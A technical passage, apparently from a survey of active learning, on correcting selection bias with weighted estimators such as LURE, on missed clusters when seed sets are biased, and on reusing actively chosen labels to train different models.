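
$$9 \times 0.05 \times 2 \times 0.1 + 0.55 \times \frac{0.1}{0.55} \times 2.0 = 0.29$$

The weighted estimate also varies less than the estimate from random sampling. One weighted draw gives either 0.20 or 0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.08, while one random draw gives either 0.1 or 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.57. Farquhar and colleagues proved that every weighted draw would give the right answer if the selection probabilities were exactly proportional to the losses, but in practice nobody knows the losses before labelling.

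Later draws need more care, because annotators don't label the same example twice. Suppose the rule draws the hard example first. The second draw can reach only the nine easy ones, so its weighted loss covers only their share of the mean, 0.09. The other 0.20 comes from the hard example, whose loss is already known. The plain unbiased risk estimator (PURE) adds that known part back. At step $m$ it forms

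$$a_m = \frac{L_{i_m}}{N q_m} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{m-1} L_{i_t}$$

where $q_m$ is the probability with which the rule chose example $i_m$ from those still unlabelled. PURE is the average of $a_1$ to $a_M$.

Even under random sampling, PURE gives early labels more weight than late ones. The levelled version, LURE, combines the same estimates in different proportions to remove this quirk, and its results usually vary less. It gives the example from step $m$ the weight

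$$v_m = 1 + (\rho_m - 1)\,\frac{N-M}{N-m}, \qquad \rho_m = \frac{1/(N-m+1)}{q_m}$$

and training then minimises $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m v_m L_{i_m}$. The parts of the formula work as follows:

- $N-m+1$ is the number of examples still unlabelled just before step $m$. Random sampling would choose each with probability $1/(N-m+1)$, so $\rho_m$ is that probability divided by the actual one.
- Subtracting 1 from $\rho_m$ leaves zero if the two probabilities match. The result is negative for an example that the rule favoured and positive for one that it tended to avoid.
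- $(N-M)/(N-m)$ sets the size of the correction. It equals 1 for the last label and is smaller for earlier ones, whose known losses also count in every later estimate.
- Adding 1 makes the expected weight 1 at every step.

With two labels from the pool of ten, and the probabilities rescaled after the first draw so that they still sum to 1, there are three possible outcomes:

| First label | Second label | Probability | Weights | Estimated mean loss |
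|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Easy | 0.55 | 0.27 and 1.00 | 0.323 |
| Easy | Hard | 0.26 | 1.89 and 0.19 | 0.286 |
| Easy | Easy | 0.19 | 1.89 and 2.11 | 0.200 |

The estimates again average 0.29. The weights take almost no computation, but a team has to record each selection probability when it makes the choice.

### Every example needs a chance of selection

LURE is unbiased only if every unlabelled example has a non-zero probability of selection at every step. Top-k selection, which labels the $k$ highest-scoring examples, violates this. In the pool of ten, it would choose the hard example with probability 1, giving it a weight of 0.1, so the estimate would always be 0.20 and omit the 0.09 that the nine easy examples contribute. No weight can recover that 0.09, because the team would collect the same label whether the easy examples had losses of 0.1 or 1.0.

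A team can turn almost any acquisition function into a random rule. Softmax selection draws example $i$, with score $s_i$, with probability

$$q_i = \frac{e^{T s_i}}{\sum_j e^{T s_j}}$$

where a higher $T$ favours the top scorers more strongly, like $\beta$ in PowerBALD. Epsilon-greedy selection instead picks uniformly at random with a small probability $\epsilon$ and takes the top scorer the rest of the time. The noise that Kirsch and colleagues added to scores to vary their batches also works, as long as no score is exactly zero.

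A very small selection probability removes the bias but makes the estimates erratic. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ in the pool of ten, each easy example has a 1% chance of being selected and a weight of 10. The estimate is 0.22 in 91% of draws and 1.00 in the other 9%. It still averages 0.29, but its standard deviation is 0.22, nearly three times that under the original probabilities.

Theorists therefore usually assume that every example has some minimum probability of selection. Farquhar and colleagues need this minimum to prove that LURE converges to the population risk as labels accumulate. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) also assumes one for active learning in which examples arrive one at a time. If a whole group of examples has almost no chance of selection, a project may run out of budget before the correction helps.

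### Why correction helped linear regression and not neural networks

Farquhar and colleagues' linear regression experiment used a pool of 101 points, with 5 in a small cluster on the left and 96 in two larger clusters on the right. The true curve is flat on the left and rises unevenly on the right, so no straight line fits all three clusters. The selection rule favoured points far from those already labelled, which gave the small cluster too much influence over the line. Across 1,000 runs, training with PURE or LURE gave a lower test loss than ordinary training and came close to the best possible loss with only a few labels.

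Uy's logistic regressions on the telescope data may have suffered in the same way.

For the neural network experiment, Farquhar and colleagues made MNIST harder by replacing 10% of the training labels with random ones and making the most common digit 100 times as frequent as the rarest. They used a Bayesian network, which learns a range of plausible values for each of its roughly 80,000 weights. They started with ten random labelled images, then added one at a time using softmax selection on BALD scores. After every third label, they trained separate networks on the same images with PURE, with LURE and with no correction.

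When used to measure the loss of a network that had already finished training, PURE and LURE both removed the bias, and their estimates varied about as much as the uncorrected ones or less. But when Farquhar and colleagues used these corrections during training, the networks had slightly higher test loss and slightly lower accuracy than networks trained without them, though the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The corrections also slightly hurt performance on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing photographs, and on MNIST with balanced classes. They made little difference with dropout networks.

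Their explanation involves a separate error, overfitting bias. A network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss understates the population risk, while active selection overstates it. Suppose a network's population risk is 0.50 and its loss on a random training sample is 0.30. If active selection raises the training loss to 0.45 by choosing harder examples, the two errors partly cancel. Weighting the examples would bring the training loss back to 0.30.

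Farquhar and colleagues measured overfitting bias by subtracting the LURE-weighted training loss from the test loss. For linear regression, overfitting bias was small compared with selection bias, so correcting the selection bias helped. On MNIST, the two biases were similar in size and opposite in sign. On FashionMNIST, overfitting bias was much larger than selection bias, so the correction had little benefit. They conclude that active learning can act as an accidental form of regularisation.

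These measurements fit the explanation but don't prove it. Adding 0.15 to the loss on every training example would also bring the training loss closer to the truth, without changing which model minimises it. For the bias to help, it must change what the network learns, perhaps by making it concentrate less on easy examples it already fits.

Importance weights also tend to lose their influence in neural networks for a different reason. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) tested weight ratios of up to 256 to 1. They had a strong effect early in training, but for most ratios the effect had vanished by the end. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network weights, restored some of it, but dropout didn't. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains theoretically why importance weights matter less once a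 network can separate its training data. The weights determine which errors a model makes in order to avoid others, and there is no such tradeoff when a network makes no training errors.

That could explain why the correction had so little effect on neural networks, but not why that effect was slightly harmful. Farquhar and colleagues stopped training early, when a network no longer improved on held-out images, so the correction's weights may still have had some influence.

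The correction can change which model looks better. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (Farquhar, 2022) compared the Bayesian network with a dropout network on MNIST. The Bayesian network was slightly better when both were trained without correction, but clearly worse when both were trained with LURE. On FashionMNIST, the Bayesian network was better with or without the correction.

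Farquhar and colleagues recommend the weighting correction mainly for models that overfit little and for data with very uneven classes, where selection tends to overrepresent rare examples. But a team that cares equally about every class may want that overrepresentation. Margin sampling probably benefited from it on the unbalanced data of Țifrea and colleagues, and the correction would partly undo that benefit.

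### A test with depth uncertainty networks

If the correction fails because of overfitting, it should help a neural network that overfits little, as it helped linear regression. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (Murray, Allingham and colleagues, 2021) tested this prediction. A depth uncertainty network averages predictions from each of its layers, using weights learned from the data. It can rely on shallow layers, which represent simpler functions, when labels are few, and on deeper ones as labels accumulate. *Depth Uncertainty Networks for Active Learning* (2021), a companion paper by the same team, found that these networks overfit less than dropout networks on the tasks where they performed better.

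The test used nine regression datasets, with between 308 and 45,730 examples, on subjects such as house prices and the strength of concrete. Each run began with 20 or 50 randomly chosen labelled examples and usually added 20 more per round, sampled with a softmax over BALD scores. Murray and colleagues did 40 runs per dataset, or 30 for the largest. LURE removed the bias from loss estimates, and the depth uncertainty networks overfit less than the dropout networks, but training with LURE had almost no effect on test loss.

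How much this counts against the cancellation account depends on which bias was larger, and the paper contradicts itself about that. Its introduction says that selection bias was larger than overfitting bias, but its section on overfitting says the reverse for the three datasets it presents in the main text. If overfitting bias was larger, Farquhar and colleagues would also have predicted little benefit.

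Murray and colleagues propose that weighting examples to correct selection bias removes the bias but adds variance. A few examples with large weights can dominate training, so the model depends more on which examples the selection rule happened to draw, and this cancels the gain from removing the bias. The added variance is small for a linear model because a handful of points can determine its few parameters. Murray and colleagues also argue that overfitting is a form of variance, so it adds to a model's error and can't cancel a bias.

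The MNIST results fit this explanation poorly, because LURE's estimates there varied no more than the uncorrected ones. But those were estimates of a fixed network's loss, and training depends on the gradient of the loss. Farquhar and colleagues show that the selection probabilities that minimize the variance of the loss estimates differ from those that minimize the variance of the gradients. A better test would be to train many networks on separate selections and compare how much their predictions vary with and without the weights.

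Kalkanli, Imbiriba and colleagues (2025), in *Dependency-aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Active Learning*, argue that weighting doesn't account for the dependence between labelled examples, which arises because each label influences which examples the model chooses next. They add a term to the training objective that favours parameters under which the model's past selections are probable. With entropy as the selection score, this raised accuracy after 100 labels by an average of 6 points when they added one label per round and 10.5 points when they added ten.

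The extra term may also help simply by discouraging overconfidence, whether or not dependence between the examples was doing any harm. Entropy-based selection picks uncertain examples, so those selections become more probable when the model's predictions are less confident on them than on the rest of the pool.

### Judging a model by actively chosen labels

The bias does more harm when a team uses the selected examples to evaluate a model than when it uses them for training. Most published learning curves avoid this problem because they come from simulations with a random test set. In a real project, a team may have labels only for the examples its acquisition function selected. Holding some of these out for validation doesn't help, since they are as unrepresentative as the ones used for training.

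*Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime* (Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated the effect with two overlapping classes on a line, centred at −1.5 and +1.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible classifier gets about 93% of all examples right, but only 68% of those a quarter of a unit from the boundary. Cross-validation strongly underestimated the classifier's accuracy when the labelled examples were near the boundary, and tended to overestimate it when they were far away. Uncertainty sampling favours examples near the boundary, so a team using it might keep paying for labels after its model was good enough.

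Weighting the cross-validation results by inverse selection probability didn't fix the problem in that test, and neither did the other methods Kottke and colleagues tried. The test was small, with single runs of 10 to 50 labels. Most of those labels came from narrow bands, so there were probably too few typical examples to give more weight to.

Weighting works better when a team chooses labels for testing. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) selected test examples for a finished model and estimated its loss with LURE. It calls the bias "far more harmful for testing than it is for training", since overfitting no longer offsets it. With LURE, active testing needed about half as many test labels as random sampling on CIFAR-100 and about a quarter as many on simpler image datasets.

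Good test examples differ from good training examples. The best test examples have a high expected loss, even if they are inherently ambiguous, because ambiguous cases also contribute to the population risk. BALD's score excludes this ambiguity, and it did worse than entropy for testing. A model's own entropy can also fail, because it is low for confident mistakes. With a network trained on only 250 FashionMNIST images, selecting test examples by entropy did worse than random sampling. Kossen and colleagues got better results by using a separate model to predict the first one's errors. They also gave every example a minimum selection probability to prevent extreme weights.

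In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. Across four text-classification datasets, it typically reduced the error of the loss estimate by 32% compared with random test sampling. They also developed a way to estimate that error from a single run, which is all a real project gets. Their 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time. The method did poorly in one case, which they traced to many wrong labels in the dataset.

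Active testing needs labels that were not used for training. Weighting the training labels is no substitute, because it removes only the selection bias, and the model has already fitted those examples. The simplest alternative is a random validation set, but this uses up much of a small labeling budget. With 100 random labels, a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 3 points, which is larger than most of the gains that active learning produces. A team that uses those 100 labels for training instead can't reliably tell whether active learning is helping, either for the current model or for any other model it later trains on the chosen labels.

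## Groups of examples that selection never reaches

A model can be confident and wrong about a whole group of examples. Suppose a team is training a classifier to find hate speech against religious groups, and its seed set contains no comments attacking Jews. The classifier may label such comments harmless with high confidence. Uncertainty sampling then ranks them near the bottom of the pool, so annotators never see them and the next classifier makes the same mistake.

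Researchers call this problem the missed cluster effect. Schütze, Velipasaoglu and Pedersen were the first to recognise it in text classification, in *Performance thresholding in practical text classification* (2006).

### Four groups on a line

Dasgupta (2011), in *Two faces of active learning*, illustrates the effect with data in four groups along a line. From left to right, they are:

| Group | Share of the data | Correct labels |
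|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | all negative |
| B | 5% | all positive |
| C | 5% | left half negative, right half positive |
| D | 45% | all positive |

The classifier is a single threshold. It predicts negative for everything to the left of the threshold and positive for everything to the right.

Groups A and D hold 90% of the data, so ten random examples have a 35% chance of all coming from those two. When they do, the fitted threshold falls about halfway between A and D, inside C. Uncertainty sampling picks the example nearest the threshold, so every example it picks comes from C. The threshold settles where the labels in C change from negative to positive. It then gets A, C and D right and all of B wrong, an error of 5%. A threshold between A and B would get only the negative half of C wrong, an error of 2.5%. More labels never bring the error down to 2.5%, because none of them comes from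 B.

Random sampling avoids this problem because every draw has a 5% chance of coming from B. After 100 draws, the chance of having missed B entirely is 0.6%. Random sampling also collects labels from B twice as often as negative labels from C, so the threshold between A and B eventually has the fewest training errors.

Mixing a few random labels into uncertainty sampling wouldn't be enough here. If 100 of 1,000 labels are random and the rest come from C, about five will be from B and about 450 will be negative examples from C. The better threshold then has a much higher error on the training data, unless the examples are weighted to correct for how they were sampled. A more flexible classifier could learn the right label for B without losing accuracy on C, but it would still need some labels from B.

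Dasgupta describes an algorithm that avoids this problem by keeping every threshold that is still plausible, instead of only the best one. When the seed set comes from A and D, the plausible thresholds span the whole gap between those groups. They label B differently, so the algorithm selects examples there. Query by committee uses a similar idea, but it works only if the models differ enough. If all their thresholds are near the middle of the line, they will all give B the same wrong label.

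Dasgupta and Hsu had used the same example in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (2008) to argue for a different remedy. Their method sorts the pool into nested clusters and draws random examples within each one, drawing fewer from clusters that turn out to be almost all one class. It can still lose to random sampling. Suppose one cluster is split evenly between two classes and another of the same size is split 95% to 5%. The method draws ten times as many examples from the evenly split cluster, which wastes labels if dividing that cluster further can't separate the classes.

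### Missed groups in news and biomedical text

*Improving Active Learning Recall via Disjunctive Boolean Constraints* (Velipasaoglu, Schütze and Pedersen, 2007) reports that after 100 rounds of active learning on a collection of Reuters news, about a third of the relevant documents were in clusters that selection had missed.

Precision is the share of a classifier's flagged documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that it flags. In one news category, uncertainty sampling reached a precision of 83% but a recall of only 54% after 200 rounds. Training on every available label gave a recall of 77%. The missed cluster effect should produce high precision with low recall, because the classifier is usually right about documents like those it has seen and doesn't flag the others.

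As a remedy, Velipasaoglu and colleagues restricted selection to documents containing at least one of ten terms characteristic of the labelled set. Across 43 categories, this raised recall by a relative 5.1% on average, but it made no difference in the small categories. The terms come from documents already labelled, so selection would still miss any group whose documents contain none of these terms.

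In *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning* (2009), Tomanek, Laws and colleagues studied classes that active learning overlooks completely. They combined news and biomedical sentences into a collection where words naming cancers outnumbered words naming people by about nine to one, and no sentence mentioned both. They then ran margin sampling, starting from a seed set of 20 sentences that mentioned neither cancers nor people.

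The model ignored words naming people for more than 4,000 labelled words in one run that selected single words, and for almost 30,000 in another that selected whole sentences. Its margins for these words were large during this time, so it was confidently wrong about them. It recovered by accident, when it selected a person's name as an uncertain example of a cancer. The label reduced its confidence about other names, so it selected more of them, and its score on people then rose steeply.

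The problem was smaller in a real biomedical collection, where about 26% of the sentences that mentioned the common class also mentioned the rare one. Selecting whole sentences therefore brought in rare examples by chance, but selecting single words still led the model to neglect the rare class.

An unbalanced start can also have lasting effects even when it doesn't completely hide a class. *Interpretable Active Learning* (2017) tracked racial groups in a ProPublica dataset and found that initial differences in the model's uncertainty about them persisted as labelling continued.

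### Seed sets that cover only part of a rare class

Missed groups can also lie inside a single rare class. Josh Attenberg and Foster Provost observed this in 2011 and warned that overall scores hide it. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) tested whether it still happens with a pretrained language model, whose features might already separate the missing groups.

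When a class makes up 1% of a collection, 1,000 random labels yield only about ten examples of it. Teams therefore often build the seed set with a keyword search, but the search favours some parts of the class. Silcock and Löwe give the example of searching for news about contraception with the phrase "birth control", which finds articles that lean heavily towards Catholic perspectives even though it looks like a precise search term.

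They created extreme versions of this bias in two collections:

- AG News contains news articles. The target class was world news and sport together, cut down to 1% of the data, and the biased seed set contained only world news.
- Measuring Hate Speech contains social media comments. The target class was hate speech against religious groups, at 1.34% of the data, and the biased seed set contained only comments attacking Muslims.

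Silcock and Löwe compared nine methods, including random sampling, and ran each one 25 times with DistilRoBERTa, a small pretrained language model. Every seed set had 50 target documents and 50 others. Each method then added 100 labels in each of ten rounds, for a total of 1,100 including the seed set. Silcock and Löwe also ran unbiased versions, in which the target documents in the seed set were a random sample of the whole class.

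These are the results with biased seed sets. "Omitted" is recall on the groups missing from the seed set, and "included" is recall on the group it contained.

| Method | AG News, F1 | AG News, omitted | Hate speech, F1 | Hate speech, omitted | Hate speech, included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.41 | 56% | 0.13 | 17% | 49% |
| Least confidence | 0.73 | 90% | 0.06 | 2% | 10% |
| BALD | 0.68 | 87% | 0.10 | 9% | 23% |
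| Core-set | 0.69 | 90% | 0.10 | 16% | 30% |
| BADGE | 0.71 | 91% | 0.12 | 10% | 22% |
| CAL | 0.70 | 86% | 0.12 | 14% | 20% |
| Discriminative active learning (DAL) | 0.63 | 91% | 0.16 | 55% | 53% |
| Class-balanced DAL, version 1 | 0.67 | 91% | 0.18 | 37% | 34% |
| Class-balanced DAL, version 2 | 0.72 | 90% | 0.14 | 12% | 29% |

On AG News, the biased start did little harm. Every active method found at least 86% of the omitted sports articles, probably because sport is easy to recognise after a few labels. On hate speech, only DAL and the first class-balanced version found more of the omitted groups than random sampling did.

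Least confidence's selections partly fit the feedback loop. The omitted groups made up 64% of the target comments in the hate-speech pool, but only 39% of the 69 that least confidence selected. That is still about 27 comments, whereas 1,000 random labels would include only about eight from these groups. Least confidence therefore selected more of these comments than random sampling would, but its classifier recognised fewer of them.

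The loop can't fully explain its 2% recall. The classifier also found only 10% of the comments attacking Muslims, although its seed set contained 50 of them. Even with an unbiased seed set, least confidence found only 5% of the target class. Many of the comments it selected were probably harmless but resembled hate speech, and training on them may have made the classifier less likely to flag any comment.

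### How discriminative active learning escapes the loop

Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Discriminative Active Learning*, designed DAL to work in these steps:

1. Take the features that the current classifier computes for each example.
2. Train a separate network, the discriminator, to tell labelled examples from unlabelled ones using those features.
3. Select a few examples that the discriminator most confidently identifies as unlabelled.
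4. Count them as labelled, retrain the discriminator and select again until the batch is full. Annotators then label the whole batch.

Step 4 keeps the batch from filling up with near-copies. Silcock and Löwe used 20 selections of five documents each. They also stopped training the discriminator once it classified 98% of its training examples correctly, because a perfect fit would give every unlabelled example a high score.

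If $n_U$ unlabelled and $n_L$ labelled examples have similar features, a good discriminator gives them a probability of being unlabelled of about

$$\frac{n_U}{n_U + n_L}$$

With 100 unlabelled and 10 labelled examples, the score is 0.91. With 100 unlabelled and no labelled examples, it is 1. The formula doesn't use the classifier's prediction, so a missing group can get the highest score even when the classifier is sure that it doesn't belong to the target class. On MNIST, Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz found no correlation between DAL's ranking of the pool and the ranking by uncertainty.

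On hate speech, 94 of the 101 target comments DAL selected came from the omitted groups. But DAL still depends on the classifier's features, and it would overlook the omitted comments too if those features made them look the same as harmless ones already labelled.

Core-set selection also ignores the predicted probabilities, yet it recovered no more of the omitted groups than random sampling. Silcock and Löwe say their experiments don't explain the difference. Gissin and Shalev-Shwartz point out that core-set selection covers sparse regions as thoroughly as dense ones, which uses up labels on isolated examples. They say DAL should instead label the same proportion of every region. That might explain why core-set selection did poorly, but not why DAL did well. The omitted comments were less than 1% of the pool, so proportional coverage would have selected about eight of them, whereas DAL selected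 94.

The features may matter more. Silcock and Löwe gave DAL the input to the classifier's final layer, but gave core-set selection an average over all the words in a document, rescaled to a standard length. The final-layer input may separate hate speech from harmless comments more clearly. Running core-set selection on the same features as DAL would test this.

An earlier experiment on images gives some support to DAL's approach. *Deep Active Learning via Open Set Recognition* (2020) removed whole classes from the seed set. Its method, which looks for images unlike those already labelled, was better than core-set selection and random sampling at choosing useful images from the missing classes. It also beat VAAL, which, like DAL, trains a network to tell labelled from unlabelled images.

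DAL isn't a good default for every task. It lost 70% of its comparisons with random sampling in Ghose and Nguyen's study of text classification. On AG News with a biased seed set, it selected only 83 target articles, while least confidence selected 219 and had a higher F1. DAL selects examples that look unlike the labelled set, and when the target class is rare, most of those examples are irrelevant.

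The class-balanced versions are meant to fix this by choosing from similar numbers of documents the classifier places inside and outside the target class. That makes selection depend on the classifier's predictions again. On AG News, 50–60% of the documents predicted to be in the target class were in it, and version 2 selected 335 target articles. On hate speech, about 10% were, and version 2 selected 55 target comments.

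### How an overall score hides a missing group

F1 counts every target document equally, so a small group has little effect on it. Suppose a classifier has 90% precision and finds 90% of a target class, for an F1 of 0.90. If it missed every member of a group that makes up a tenth of the class, but kept the same precision and the same recall on the rest, its F1 would fall only to 0.85.

The hate-speech results show the same problem, even though the omitted groups made up more than half of the target class. BADGE, random sampling and DAL had F1 scores of 0.12, 0.13 and 0.16, none significantly below the best, but their recall on the omitted groups was 10%, 17% and 55%. A researcher who used the BADGE classifier to compare abuse of different religions would undercount most of the groups that the seed set left out.

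In a real project, the team usually has no labels for such groups, so it can't measure what it missed. If it knew which groups were absent, it could search for them directly. *DEUCE* (2025) notes that many proposed remedies for missed clusters and unbalanced classes rely on a labelled subset, which helps little when that subset is also missing a group.

Silcock and Löwe's evidence for DAL comes mainly from one dataset, because the biased seed set did little harm on the other. Their seed sets were more biased than most keyword searches would produce, since all the target documents came from one group. They tested one classifier and one budget. The hate-speech test set had only 63 comments from the omitted groups, including just one attacking Mormons.

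None of the nine methods produced a classifier reliable enough to use alone on hate speech. Precision was below 0.2 for all of them, so more than four in five flagged comments were false alarms. DAL's average F1 and recall imply a precision of about 0.1. At those averages, it would find about 60 of the 110 target comments in the test set and wrongly flag more than 500 others.

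## Reusing actively chosen labels to train a different model

Labels usually stay in use longer than the model used to select them. Labelling by hand is expensive and better models appear often, so a team that upgrades its classifier will normally train the new one on its existing labels. The acquisition model, whose predictions determined which examples to label, then differs from the successor model, which is trained on those labels.

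Some teams plan from the start to use two models. The final model may be too slow to retrain after every batch, so they use a faster one to select the examples to label (van Tulder and Loog, 2022, *On the reusability of samples in active learning*). In natural language processing, teams often collect labels before choosing a model.

Uncertainty sampling picks examples near one model's decision boundary. A new model with a different boundary may already classify those examples with confidence. Their labels would then improve it little, as in Mussmann and Liang's analysis of logistic regression, even if they were very useful to the first model.

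That would explain why the benefit of active learning disappears, but not why a successor sometimes does worse than it would with labels for randomly chosen examples. For it to do worse, the labeled set must also lack examples the successor needs. *General Reusability* (Hahn, Huseljic and colleagues, 2024) shows this with points in two interlocking crescents. A small network chose which points to label and separated the crescents almost perfectly. Other networks, differing only slightly in size and training settings, did much worse with the same labels, although each could do well with labels it had chosen itself.

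### Every pairing of models in text classification

Lowell and colleagues trained their SVM, CNN and LSTM on labels that each of the others had chosen, with the same collections and budgets as in their same-model tests. The successor beat random sampling in only 48 of 128 transfers (37.5%), compared with 60.9% when each model chose its own labels. Their published accuracies give these wins over random sampling for each pairing:

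| Labels chosen by | SVM trained | CNN trained | LSTM trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 10 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| CNN | 9 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| LSTM | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 10 of 24 |

Every model beat random sampling more often when trained on examples it had chosen itself than on examples chosen by another model, and no pairing of different models beat random sampling more than half the time. The Subjectivity dataset, where active learning had never lost when the same model chose the examples and trained on them, accounted for 19 of the 48 wins with different models. Even there, switching models could turn a gain into a loss. With entropy sampling and 20% of the pool labelled, the LSTM scored 87.6 when trained on its own choices, 86.7 on random examples, 86.3 on the SVM's choices and 85.8 on the CNN's.

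The largest loss was on Customer Reviews. With 20% of the pool labelled, the CNN scored 65.2 when trained on reviews chosen by a committee of LSTMs and 74.1 when trained on randomly chosen reviews. About 64% of the reviews belong to the larger class, so a classifier that always predicted that class would have done almost as well as the CNN trained on the committee's choices.

A mismatch between the models can't be the whole explanation, because the LSTM also did worse with the committee's labels, scoring 65.4 compared with 68.0 on random labels. The committee seems to have picked a set that no model could learn much from, and the SVM and CNN lost more because they did better with random labels. When the CNN was trained on the SVM's labels for the same collection, it beat random sampling in all four comparisons.

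### Entity recognition and learned features

Transfer worked much better for finding names in text. Of 16 transfers between the CRF and the neural network, 15 beat random sampling and one tied, with gains of up to 1.6 points. With 10% of OntoNotes labelled, the CRF scored 73.8 when trained on random labels, 75.5 on labels it had chosen itself and 75.4 on labels the network had chosen by uncertainty. With 20% labelled, the network did better on the CRF's labels (85.2) than on its own (84.9).

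Lowell and colleagues don't explain the difference between the tasks. Most words in a news story aren't names, so a sentence with several unfamiliar names may be useful to any model, wherever the model's decision boundaries lie.

The researchers checked whether training on labels chosen by another model changes the features that a network learns. For each test text, they ranked all the others by how similar the network's features for them were to its features for that text. They compared these rankings between a network trained on its own choices and the same network trained on another model's choices. The average rank correlations ranged from 0.956 to 0.997, where 1 means identical rankings.

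The correlation was 0.988 even for the CNN trained on the LSTM committee's Customer Reviews labels, although with 20% of the pool labelled, that CNN scored 9.7 points below the one trained on its own committee's labels. The correlation therefore doesn't capture what lowered the score. Both networks started from the same pretrained word vectors, which may keep the rankings similar whatever the labels. The problem could also be in the last layer, which turns features into a predicted class. If so, retraining that layer on a modest random sample might recover much of the loss, but the study didn't test this.

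### Mixed results from older models

The earliest studies disagreed. In 1994, David Lewis and Jason Catlett reported good results using a logistic regression to choose training texts for a decision tree. In 2004, Jason Baldridge and Miles Osborne found that labels chosen by uncertainty sampling could make a different classifier worse. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (Katragadda, Cody and colleagues, 2023) summarises that work and says that labels for randomly chosen examples transferred better.

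Tomanek and Morik (2011), in *Inspecting Sample Reusability for Active Learning*, tested many pairs of models on general classification tasks and entity recognition. Later papers describe the results differently. According to Hahn and colleagues, most pairs chose labels that were better for each other than random ones. Van Tulder and Loog call the results inconclusive, because no pairing always worked and the data didn't support plausible rules such as "similar classifiers work well together". Both descriptions can be right, since transfer may usually help even if no one can predict when.

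Tomanek and Morik scored a transfer by comparing the successor's gain with the gain from its own choices. If $A$ is the area under the successor's learning curve with each set of labels, the score is

$$\frac{A_{\text{other}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{random}}} - 1$$

A score of 0 means that another model's labels were as good as the successor's own, and −1 means they were only as good as random ones. The score becomes extreme when the successor gains little from its own choices. The CNN's accuracies in the Customer Reviews example give a score of about −12, because the CNN's own committee improved on random sampling by only 0.8 points.

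Hahn and colleagues drop the denominator and average the difference from random sampling over several models. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with networks of different depths and several training methods, they found that the acquisition model's own accuracy, which most studies report, poorly predicts how useful the labels it chose will be to other models. Training the acquisition model on unlabelled images as well tends to raise its accuracy but could make those labels less reusable.

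A team that doesn't know its final model might look for an acquisition model whose labels suit most successors. *Practical Active Learning with Model Selection for Small Data* (Pardakhti, Mandal and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that SVMs are a better choice for this than nearest-neighbour or naive Bayes classifiers. The transfers in text classification support the idea only slightly. When the successor was a CNN, the SVM's labels beat random sampling in 50% of comparisons and the LSTM's labels did in 46%. When the successor was an LSTM, the SVM's labels beat random sampling in 25% of comparisons and the CNN's labels did in 21%.

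No acquisition model can suit every successor. Van Tulder and Loog argue that any active learning rule must collect fewer labels than random sampling from some part of the data, and a model that depends on that part will learn more from random labels. Weighting the labels to remove statistical bias doesn't solve this. If a region holds a fifth of the pool, about 20 of 100 random labels would come from it. If active learning collects only two labels there, giving each ten times its normal weight restores the region's total influence, but a successor that must draw a detailed boundary there still has only two examples. The successors that would do better with random labels may not include the one a team wants to use.

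### When the choosing model and the trained model match

A mismatch of this kind helped cause a disagreement between two large benchmarks. In 2018, Yazhou Yang and Marco Loog compared selection rules for logistic regression on 44 two-class datasets and found that uncertainty sampling did best on most of them. In *A Comparative Survey* (2021), Zhan and colleagues instead favoured Learning Active Learning (LAL) for two-class problems. LAL learns its selection rule from data.

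Lu, Li and Lin (2023), in *Re-Benchmarking Pool-Based Active Learning for Binary Classification*, found that the second benchmark had used logistic regression, which draws a straight boundary, to choose training examples for an SVM that can draw a curved one. The examples with the most uncertain predictions under logistic regression were often not the most uncertain under the SVM.

The repeated comparison covered 26 two-class datasets, with between 106 and 11,055 examples each, and 17 selection methods. The methods included uncertainty sampling for the SVM, based either on its own uncertainty or on that of the logistic regression. Each run started with 20 randomly chosen labeled examples and added one at a time until it had used the whole pool. Each method had 100 runs on small datasets and ten on large ones. The main measure was accuracy averaged over the learning curve.

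When the model selecting examples matched the model being trained, uncertainty sampling was the best method on 18 of the 26 datasets. On those 18, it beat random sampling by 1.1 points on average and by 3.0 at most. These figures include late rounds, when every method has labelled nearly the same examples, so the leads at smaller budgets may have been larger. When the logistic regression selected the examples, uncertainty sampling wasn't among the top eight methods by average rank, but LAL was. On an artificial dataset called Banana, uncertainty sampling averaged 80.5%, compared with 89.3% for random sampling.

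In pairings of logistic regression, the SVM and a random forest, using the same model to select examples and to train on them worked better on 22 datasets. A few mismatched pairs did slightly better on others, perhaps because a different model picks more varied examples.

Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) added more datasets, selection methods and models in *An Expanded Benchmark That Rediscovers and Affirms the Edge of Uncertainty Sampling*. Uncertainty sampling again had an advantage over the other methods when the model choosing the examples and the model trained on them were compatible. It was less effective when the two models were different.

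The mismatch is a convincing explanation for why the benchmarks ranked uncertainty sampling differently, since changing the acquisition model moved uncertainty sampling from below LAL to first place. It doesn't explain every difference between the benchmarks, because Zhan and colleagues' code for random sampling also took examples in their stored order. On Spambase, a set of emails, random sampling's average accuracy was 69%, but it rose to 91% in the 2023 rerun. An active method that scored 92% would have appeared to lead random sampling by 23 points instead of about one.

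Active learning isn't reliable even when the model that selects the examples matches the one trained on them. In the 2023 benchmark, ten of the 17 methods had no significant advantage over random sampling on most datasets, and on four datasets fewer than three methods had a significant advantage. These conditions were favourable, because the methods chose one example at a time, which avoids batches of near-duplicates.

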